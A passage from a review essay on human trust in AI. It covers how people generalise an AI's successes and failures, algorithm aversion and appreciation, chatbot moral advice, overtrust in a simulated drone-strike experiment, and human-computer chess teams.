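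This matters when someone has to decide which work to give an AI. Suppose a manager has ten easy problems and ten hard ones. People solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of both. The manager should give the AI only the hard problems, which produces an average of 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 if the AI does everything and 10.1 if people do.

A manager who projects fully will not keep to that arrangement. The manager sees the AI solve 66% of the hard problems and concludes that it is much more able than people. In a standard model for scoring school tests, someone that able would solve about 96% of the easy problems, so the manager gives the AI those too. When it solves only 66% of them, the manager lowers the estimate of its ability. But the single level of ability that best fits both results still implies that the AI solves about 90% of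 the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones. Both figures are higher than the human ones, so the manager continues to give the AI all the work.

If the AI's results had made it look less able than people, the manager would have stopped using it for both kinds of problem. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection, using an AI for only one kind is never a stable outcome, even when it is the best choice. Not using it at all is always stable, because a manager who never tries the AI never sees evidence that it might be good.

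They tested this prediction with the same success rates. In each of 60 practice rounds, participants chose whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, then saw the result. Finally, they chose who would solve ten problems of each kind. In one version, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. In the other, the instructions called it a black box and avoided human language.

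With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% with the black box. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. These figures are imprecise because the groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier experiment with 309 people, it was also true that fewer participants gave the AI both kinds of problem when it was a black box, but no more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so in the smaller experiment they labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level.

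People also expected less of the black box than of Morgan from the start, which could have discouraged them from giving it all the work. But the difference remained after the researchers accounted for these expectations. Another result supports their explanation more directly. Participants who thought Morgan was good at one kind of problem also tended to think it was good at the other, while by the end of practice the two judgments were unrelated for the black box. Even with Morgan, though, more than half of the participants found the best division of work, so most were not projecting fully after 60 rounds of feedback.

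*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reviews research in which human-like features led people to credit AI systems with more competence and benevolence than the systems had. Dreyfuss and Raux show that such features may also do harm by suggesting that a system's strengths and weaknesses are like a person's, which can lead people to trust it too little as well as too much.

The researchers found too little trust in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but half of the parents saw mistakes that a person might make and the other half saw stranger ones. For example, someone who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat (a plausible mistake) or on which baby food is best (a strange one).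 The strange mistakes reduced parents' trust by 75% more than the plausible ones did. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as very useful, so many who turned it down because of a few odd mistakes were probably missing good advice.

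### Which successes people generalise from

People are selective about which successes and failures they carry over from one task to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 tasks. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate.

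For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model called BERT to find pairs that would change people's minds. BERT predicted that seeing a model answer a chemistry question wrongly would make people doubt that it could answer one about metabolism, but that seeing it answer a question about a television comedy would have little effect on how well they expected it to do at arithmetic. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer was more likely to change people's estimates than a right one, with average probabilities of 46% and 32%.

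This pattern fits the idea that people have a rough sense of which abilities go together. It seems to conflict with the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which beliefs carried over between grammar, travel and pictures. But one answer is much weaker evidence than ten, and people may form a general opinion of an assistant more readily after working with it for half an hour than after seeing an unnamed model answer one question.

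Vafa and colleagues also point out that a more capable model can do worse in practice if people choose what to use it for. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Users of the second may see it solve an advanced problem and trust it with all their mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong.

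The researchers compared eight language models on how closely their performance would match people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, came first if users were willing to rely on a model when they thought it was more likely right than wrong. It came last if they required 99% confidence, because people would have been too sure of it. But the scores in the second case were close, at 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best of the others. The expectations were also predicted by BERT, not collected directly from people. All of these models are now obsolete, and the result is mainly useful as an early warning that better performance doesn't necessarily make a system's limits easier to see.

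### How distrust spreads after a failure

A failure can also affect trust in systems that were not involved in it. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies (3,724 participants in total) on the use of AI in government, including benefits allocation and law enforcement. People generalised an AI system's failure more broadly than a human official's. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as an out-group whose members are much alike, while seeing other people as individuals.

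Biswas and colleagues describe two experiments with similar results. In one, by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, people who had used an algorithm that performed badly became less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In the other, by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, people who had seen one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of all AIs. Seeing a person behave the same way had less effect on their opinion of other people.

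These results are evidence against the idea that trust in AI always spreads too easily. Here distrust spreads from one system to another, while in most of the other experiments people judged a single system on several tasks. Both kinds of generalisation could affect the same user, who might trust an assistant's travel plans because it is good at grammar, then stop using it after reading that another company's assistant had made a serious mistake.

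Failures should often change people's minds more than successes do. Someone might expect an assistant to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it give eight right answers and two wrong ones. Another right answer should raise their estimate only to about 82%, but a wrong one should lower it to about 73%. The better people expect a system to be, the more a failure should lower their estimate. Wrong answers had the greater effect in the study by Vafa and colleagues, but that alone does not show that people are unfair to AI.

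It may also be reasonable to generalise more from an AI's failure than from a person's. If two government agencies use systems based on the same underlying model, a fault in one is a reason to check the other. Two officials in different agencies share much less. But a fault in one system is no reason to distrust another that a different company built in a different way, and people who see all AI systems as alike won't make that distinction.

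### Trust in ability and permission to act

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) seems to show that people judge AI separately for each task. In the study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, send messages and run commands on a computer. They used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission. After each task, they rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5.

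Trust averaged 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. The students also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, which averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. The risk of a serious mistake cannot explain the difference on its own, because submitting the wrong assignment could have harmed a student more than sending a clumsy email. But the students could check the agent's choice of file before submitting it, whereas the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 students complained about this. One admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for review.

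Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust for each task rather than for the agent as a whole. However, much of the change was in how far the students wanted the agent to act without permission, which is different from how capable they thought it was. A person can believe that an assistant writes good emails and still want to read them before they go out. The researchers suggest that beliefs about competence may carry over between tasks, as in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, while people decide separately how much control to give up.

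The ratings are consistent with that. Trust in the agent was almost the same across the four tasks other than the email, even though those tasks were quite different from one another. The students also rated the agent's work on the email as its least successful, with an average of 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 on the other tasks, so some of the drop in trust may have been a response to its performance. The sample was small, and all the students had experience with chatbots.

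### How much carry-over is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational person would start fresh with each unrelated task, so they treat any carry-over of trust as a bias. That standard is too strict for someone who doesn't yet know whether the tasks are related. Some carry-over is justified unless the two abilities are uncorrelated, and language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

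If abilities vary equally on both tasks and the correlation between them is 0.3, a carry-over of three points in ten is about right. A correlation of 0.3 is near the bottom of the range Brand and colleagues found between quiz topics, and it may be too low for AI systems. The participants' more obvious mistake was to expect about the same accuracy on every task. It would have been more sensible to start from how well such assistants usually do on the new task, then adjust for how good this one had been so far. But participants may have known little about how well such assistants usually do. By the third task, they also had reason to carry over less, because they had already seen that the assistant was much better at one task than another.

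The participants in the experiment by Marks and colleagues are harder to defend, because they had seen each source classify 20 shapes. The accurate sources got 16 right, which is about 47 times as likely for someone who is right 80% of the time as for someone who is guessing. With evidence that strong, political agreement should have made almost no difference, even to someone who thought it was a sign of good judgment. But participants had to keep track of four sources while answering political questions in between, and few could have kept an accurate count. They may have filled the gaps in their memory with their general impression of each source.

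Human projection is a mistake only to the extent that the tasks that are hard for an AI differ from those that are hard for people, and with ChatGPT 3.5 the difference was extreme. If a system failed mostly on problems that people also find hard, projection would predict its performance fairly well. It is therefore worth finding out which tasks are hard for a system before inferring from its successes what else it can do.

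To show whether people carry over the right amount of trust, researchers would need to give some participants an assistant whose abilities are closely related to each other and others an assistant whose abilities are not. Reasonable people would learn to carry over more trust in the first case. None of these experiments made that comparison. The best evidence that people pay attention to how abilities are related comes from Vafa and colleagues, who could better predict changes in belief when they knew whether two questions came from the same task. Dreyfuss and Raux's results suggest that the relationship people assume also depends on whether the system has a name and a human-like logo, which are irrelevant.

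### Tasks without feedback

Almost all of these tasks had answers the researchers could check, and in most of the experiments participants also learned who had been right. They could therefore correct a mistaken first impression, but they did so slowly. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people changed their beliefs only about half as much as probability theory implies they should.

For example, suppose someone starts a new task expecting an assistant to be right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier answers. The assistant then gets three of the next ten right. The person's estimate should fall to 50%, but if they update only half as much as they should, it falls to 60%. If they never learn which answers were right, it stays at 70%. Even a modest carry-over of trust could therefore last much longer in a domain where nobody can check the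 answers.

A few of the experiments come closer to the situation of people who need advice in a domain where they cannot check it. In Brand and colleagues' quiz, players never learned whether their answers were right, yet they still chose sensibly whom to copy. However, they had seen one another's scores on each topic in the first round, and people in an uncheckable domain have no such scores to consult. Marks and colleagues stopped giving feedback once participants could choose which sources to consult. Participants continued to favour sources who shared their politics, and without feedback they could not find out that this made them less accurate.

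In the student study, comparing internship offers was the task that depended most on personal judgment, since the best offer partly depends on what a student wants. The students could check the salaries and commuting times, but the agent's final recommendation had no correct answer to check it against. They gave the agent an average trust rating of 3.95 for this task, slightly higher than for finding a payment deadline in a folder. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that the students trusted the agent less when they couldn't tell whether it was right.

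## When people take advice from algorithms

Many studies compare advice from machines with advice from people, and they help show whether people defer to algorithms mainly where they can check the answers, or elsewhere too. An algorithm can be anything from a simple statistical formula to a chatbot. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, while algorithm aversion means giving it less weight for that reason, even when the algorithm performs better than a person.

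### How far people move

In the usual experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees some advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 pounds and settles on 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it fully.

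How much weight she should give it depends on how accurate she and the adviser are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of her own errors and σ₂ that of the adviser's. An adviser as accurate as she is deserves a weight of 0.5, and one whose errors are half as large deserves 0.8. People usually give another person's advice only 0.30 to 0.35, according to research that Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) review in *Algorithm appreciation*. A low weight for an algorithm's advice may therefore reflect a general reluctance to take advice, which is why experiments need a comparison with human advice.

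### Early experiments on aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates, using application details such as test scores and interview ratings. In two other studies, people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants first saw how a statistical model did on 10 or 15 practice cases, made practice forecasts of their own, did both or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base a cash bonus on the model's forecasts or a person's (their own, in most of the studies).

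The model was more accurate in all five studies. Its average error in the first was 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants, and its error with airline passengers was about half theirs. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing their own larger mistakes had no consistent effect on their confidence in themselves.

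Seeing a system fail can be a good reason to expect less of it, but these participants were choosing between two forecasters and had usually seen which one was better. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the model make mistakes either preferred it or were indifferent, though many later writers have cited the experiment as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

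Logg and colleagues studied how people respond to advice before seeing any results. In one experiment, they gave all participants the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers.

| Task | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" | Weight of advice from "people" |
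|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' positions in the next music chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how a stranger would rate a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

Some of these answers are easier to check than others. A scale would show the man's weight and the next chart would show the songs' positions, but there is no such simple test of how funny one stranger would find another. Even so, the algorithm's advantage was similar in all three tasks, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different people and different questions.

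Even people who appreciate algorithms may defer to them too little. In a study of another 671 participants, Logg and colleagues told some that their advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that an algorithm had produced it from 314 people's estimates. Participants gave advice from the person a weight of 0.24 and advice from the algorithm a weight of 0.34. The weights should have been about 0.5 for the person and close to 1 for the algorithm, because an average of hundreds of estimates is usually much more accurate than a single guess.

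People also prefer their own judgment to other people's. When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm to another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves. Seventy professionals in American national security gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. On three forecasts, about Tesla's sales, sanctions for cyber attacks and Brexit, they did worse than ordinary participants who believed the same advice came from an algorithm. Three questions are too few to measure how good the professionals were at forecasting, but their experience did not justify discounting this advice.

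Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found in *Let the Machine Decide* that people resisted advice from algorithms more when a task seemed subjective. They ran advertisements offering financial or dating advice from either a person or an algorithm. People clicked on the two financial advertisements about equally often, but clicked on the algorithm's dating advertisement much less often than on the human adviser's.

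In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues tested how willing people were to rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. They told some participants that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others that prices depend on feelings and intuition. The second description made people less willing to rely on the algorithm. The index's future value was equally easy to check in both cases, so people were responding to how subjective the task sounded.

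The second description had no such effect on participants who had read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Trust seems to have carried over from one task to another, since the ability to compose music is little evidence of an ability to predict share prices.

Logg and colleagues asked people to predict a stranger's taste, while people who click on a dating advertisement presumably want help with their own lives. This difference may explain why the two sets of results on romance seem to conflict.

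### Capability and personal attention

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to explain why people sometimes prefer algorithms and sometimes avoid them. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable at the task and don't think the task requires attention to a person's individual circumstances.

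When both conditions held, people preferred AI to humans by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. These differences are modest. If one random participant rated an AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples of how people's preference for AI depends on whether they think it is good at a task and whether they want personal attention. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or dating a painting. They are reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it does these well, because they want something suited to them. Running an experiment with human participants needs less personal attention, but people don't think AI is good enough at it.

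Qin and colleagues also report results for each combination of the two conditions, after removing eight extreme values. A positive number means people preferred AI.

| Is AI seen as more capable? | Does the task seem to need personal attention? | Average preference for AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 |
| No | No | −0.47 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 |

Results varied widely even within these groups. In the group most favourable to algorithms, Qin and colleagues expect 80% of true effects to lie between −0.14 and 0.67, so people in a new study could still prefer a human.

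The coders also rated how analytical each task was, but this did not predict where people would appreciate AI. For analytical tasks that needed little personal attention, people preferred humans by 0.20 standard deviations on average. Whether AI seemed better at the particular task mattered more. This supports the idea that people pay attention to competence, though their perception of it may come from a track record, an advertisement or success at something else.

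The included articles date from 2000 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about the chatbots people use now. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from two decades of experiments with consumers. They found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, but this aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years. They also found that people reacted worst to robots and other physical forms of AI, while Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for other algorithms. The two teams analysed different sets of studies, and neither result is enough to support a general rule about robots.

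### Moral advice from a chatbot

Most of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, or at least a preference someone could report. Moral questions have no comparable standard to check advice against, but people still change their moral judgments after reading a chatbot's advice.

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they showed each participant one of these answers and then one of two versions of the trolley problem. In both versions, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, someone can save them by switching the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second,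 someone can save them by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path.

Participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if the advice favoured it. In the bridge version, the advice even changed which side had a majority. The effect was almost the same whether participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT or from a human moral adviser.

Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. But the advice was randomly assigned, and the judgments that participants said they would have made anyway still differed according to the advice they saw. Many of them must therefore have underestimated its influence. They more readily admitted that others could be swayed, and thought only 67% of other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

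The size of these effects is uncertain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as preregistered, analysed only the 767 who could correctly say what the advice was and who had given it. People who remember advice may be more influenced by it than people who barely read it. The answers also contained arguments, so some participants may have been persuaded by the reasoning rather than deferring to its source. In the experiment, knowing that the advice came from a chatbot did little to reduce its influence.

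A follow-up, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), had 1,925 participants across two studies. ChatGPT's advice again affected decisions about as much as an expert's, including some decisions unrelated to morality. But decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

People may also think a chatbot's moral advice is better than a human expert's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the New York Times column The Ethicist. There was no answer key to check the advice against, so a rating of "correct" shows only that the reader agreed or was impressed. Fluent writing can impress readers,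 and language models write fluently about almost everything.

A newer model may also give different moral advice that no one can show is better. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning that it more strongly favoured saving the most lives. Someone who trusts the newer version more because it is better at mathematics will be more willing to accept this change, although skill at mathematics is not evidence that the new advice is better.

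### Random advice on whom to shoot

A question can also have a definite answer that the person deciding never learns. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) created this situation in a simulation of drone warfare, described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

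The robot described itself as able to process images but fallible, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random. In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people changed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed and almost never when it agreed. They were right 72% of the time before hearing from the robot, but only 54% of the time after it disagreed with them.

Across the experiments, participants changed their minds in roughly two thirds of their disagreements with a robot. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's announcement of the results, states less accurately that about two thirds of people let a robot change their minds. Each participant faced several disagreements and could give in to some and resist others.

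Changing an answer could be reasonable. If two observers make unrelated errors, someone who is right 72% of the time should defer to any adviser who is right more often than that. Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent changed their answers more, which suggests that they were judging its competence and not just being polite. But they had never seen it get anything right, so they were wrong to assume it was competent.

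They also had little chance of discovering the mistake. A robot as accurate as the average participant would have agreed with them in about seven of the twelve rounds, and the random one agreed in about six, a difference too small for anyone to notice reliably. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became more confident in it, by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was worthless as evidence.

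Holbrook suggests that people see AI do extraordinary things in one domain and assume it will be just as good in another. The experiment did not test this explanation, because it did not vary what participants knew about AI's achievements elsewhere. Participants were also unsure of their own answers. They changed their minds more when they were less confident at the start, so the results may not apply to people with strong opinions.

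### What people say about AI and what they do

People can seem much less willing to rely on AI in surveys than in these experiments. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had 1,491 American adults read short news items about language, medicine and dating. Half read about advances in AI and half about other scientific advances. Those who read about AI reported less trust in what they had read, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating.

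However, the items differed in more than whether they involved AI. In the dating pair, one was about romantic relationships with chatbots and the other about the role of hormones and brain chemicals in love. A reader might believe that such chatbots exist and still dislike the idea, but would have little reason to dislike a finding about hormones. The medical items were more alike. One described an algorithm for detecting cervical cancer and the other an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the difference in trust between them was by far the smallest. The choice of stories may therefore explain much of the larger differences.

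Trusting an innovation is also different from following a particular piece of advice. A person can be uneasy about AI in general and still accept its answer when a decision is hard.

People often speak unfavourably of moral advice from machines too. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser had any moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." When they agreed with the robot, they gave their own reasons, such as wanting fewer deaths. Those reasons may have been genuine, but the participants in the trolley experiment also thought their judgments were their own, so such explanations cannot show how much influence an adviser had.

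Surveys may sometimes overstate people's willingness to rely on AI. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation of AI in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. People may praise an algorithm and then keep to their own judgment, perhaps because praising it has no consequences for them. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) cite research by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

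In three experiments with 841 participants, Schaap and Bosse asked people to choose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic matters. They found little sign of a general aversion to algorithms. People cared about how good the results would be and how much control they would keep, and the importance of each depended on the context. But participants were choosing between described options, which is different from handing over a real decision.

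### The missing comparison

People clearly take algorithms' advice on questions where they cannot check the answer. It is less clear whether they take it more or less readily there than elsewhere, because these studies compare tasks that also differ in other ways. A trolley dilemma is emotional and unfamiliar as well as uncheckable, while guessing a person's weight is none of those things. Qin and colleagues tested factors including the type of AI, the study design and the unemployment rate in the participants' country, but not whether participants could check the answers.

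Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments come closest to a direct comparison. They kept the task the same and varied whether people had seen the model's past results. People relied on the model more when they hadn't seen them. If the same holds elsewhere, people may be most likely to keep trusting algorithms where nobody can see them fail. But seeing past results is different from knowing whether anyone will check the next answer, and in every group the researchers already knew the outcomes that participants were forecasting.

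A better experiment would give everyone the same question and the same advice, then tell a random half that they would soon learn the answer and the other half that they never would. If the second group gave the advice more weight, that would show that people defer more when they don't expect to find out whether the advice was right. To find out whether people adjust for a missing track record, researchers would also need to vary whether participants had seen the adviser succeed at the same task, at a different one or not at all.

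Even then, it would be hard to say how much weight the advice deserved. The best weight depends on how accurate the adviser and the person being advised are, and both are unknown in a domain where answers can't be checked. A chatbot has no track record on moral questions, which is a reason not to defer to it completely, but most people don't have one either.

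## Chess teams of humans and computers, and what was concluded from them

When neither a person nor a machine clearly has better judgment, an obvious compromise is to let them decide together. The best-known evidence that this works comes from chess. For some years, teams of people and computers seemed to play better than either could alone. Enthusiasts called these teams centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth. Business writers then applied the result to work in general.

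### From advanced chess to freestyle

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a PC during the games. He called this advanced chess. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. He thought the computers had protected both players from tactical blunders and so cancelled his advantage in calculation, but ten games are too few to be sure.

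From 2005 to 2008, the website Playchess hosted eight "freestyle" tournaments open to any combination of people and programs, known as PAL/CSS after their sponsor and organiser. At the first, two versions of Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). When four teams were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the world's strongest chess player was a grandmaster with a computer.

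Four days later, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. They won 2.5 to 1.5 against a team of a grandmaster and a colleague rated above 2600. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should expect to score less than 1%. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

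"Weak human" describes how the winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, played without help, which is all their ratings measured. *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (ChessBase, 2005), their own account, describes a great deal of skill at choosing moves with the help of chess programs. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, analysed different lines separately, then compared the evaluations of two main programs. They had studied how each program evaluated particular kinds of position. Before the decisive game, Stephen had tested ideas for the opening in hundreds of games on Playchess, and he had found one of the game's key moves in a correspondence game.

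The pair had entered anonymously because they wanted opponents to take them seriously. Anyone who judged their computer-assisted chess by their ratings in unaided chess would have trusted them too little. Their win was not just luck, since ChessBase reported that Cramton also qualified for the final of the eighth tournament.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in conventional, centaur (human plus engine) and engine-only tournaments. The skills that helped people work with engines were unrelated or negatively related to traditional chess skill. Selection may explain part of any negative relationship, because a weak player who enters centaur tournaments probably has some other strength.

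In later freestyle tournaments, programs playing alone did better. The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel reported that in the third, in 2006, specialists in computer-assisted chess beat most of the highly rated favourites, but three copies of the engine Rybka reached the tie-breaks without human help. In *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel (2007) reported that a year later a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 participants in the qualifier. It came only sixth in the final. According to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007), the winner was a team led by Vasik Rajlich, who had also won the third tournament. Rajlich had written Rybka, so his contribution to the team was not that of a typical user.

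### Scoring the teams' moves

Eight tournaments have only eight winners, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan looked at the quality of individual moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used the engine Stockfish 4 to judge 850 performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, each covering at least 100 moves. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half the places in a list of the best performances.

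Regan first ranked the performances by how often the player chose the same move as Stockfish. Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. He then ranked the performances by average error, meaning how much worse Stockfish rated the chosen moves than its own. On this measure, freestyle entrants took slightly fewer than half of the top places.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a team matches the engine on 70 moves out of 100 and loses the equivalent of 0.2 pawns on each of the others, while a computer matches it on 60 and loses 0.1 pawns on each of the others. The team has the higher matching rate, but its average error is 0.06 pawns, compared with 0.04 for the computer. Average error is probably the better guide to strength, because two different moves can be equally good and one bad mistake can lose a game. Both rankings count only the best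 performances, so they also favour a group whose performances vary widely.

The results also depend on which engine is used to evaluate the moves. An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, but many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka, so their moves might have matched its choices even when those were wrong. Stockfish 4 reduces this problem because it came out five years after the last tournament. But any engine will count a good move as a mistake if its evaluation of the position is wrong. If people improved their teams by seeing things that engines missed, this test could have lowered their scores.

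### Correspondence chess after the engines improved

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Its world championship therefore kept testing teams of humans and computers after the freestyle tournaments ended. Silver's *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship* (2022) recounts that Hans Berliner won the title in 1968, before computers were any help, with 14 points out of 16. Winning scores have since fallen, as shown by the federation's results, including ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

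| Final | Years | Champion's score from 16 games | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–68 | 14 | 12 |
| 24th | 2009–11 | 11 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 9 | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 8.5 | 1 |

The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship with two wins and fourteen draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he admits to "considerable fortune" and says that one of the wins came from a clerical error. The final's results table shows that little separated the players. Of the 136 games, 119 were draws, and the last-placed player lost 13 of the other 17. Edwards tied with three others on 9 points. All four had beaten the last-placed player and one other opponent. Edwards took the title on a tie-break because the other player he beat finished half a point higher than the ones they beat.

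Even so, Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, argues that people still direct the engines. His best example is a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov. Edwards prepared a bishop move that engines rejected, even after days of analysis, because it seemed to lose a piece. When he had them start from a position several moves later, they found that White was winning. An engine used as a judge, as in Regan's study, could have marked this winning move as an error.

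Edwards also reports that Russian players, whom sanctions had cut off from powerful computers, finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad. He takes this as proof that players need such machines. The result also suggests that hardware explains much of the difference between teams, which makes his case for human direction harder to assess. In his other article, he says games like the one against Lobanov belong to the time before neural-network engines.

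In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), Tani reports for the federation that 126 games in the next championship were draws and the other 10 were wins only because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov had died. The ten players who won this way shared the title. In the 34th final, which is still under way, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, all of them draws (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2026).

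Both sides in these games have engines, so the results compare one centaur with another and not a centaur with an engine alone. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as many players believe, even a very helpful human could not turn good defence into a win. The draws show that people can no longer gain an advantage over other well-equipped teams, but it is unclear how much, if anything, each person contributed to avoiding defeat. The federation has been trying out a tournament with prescribed openings that should produce fewer draws, according to Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025).

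Another reason to think the human share is now small is that engines have improved much more than people have. Bilalic, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found steady improvement over four decades, but no significant effect so far from neural-network engines. As the gap widens, the human partner has fewer chances to correct the engine.

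### The lesson for other work

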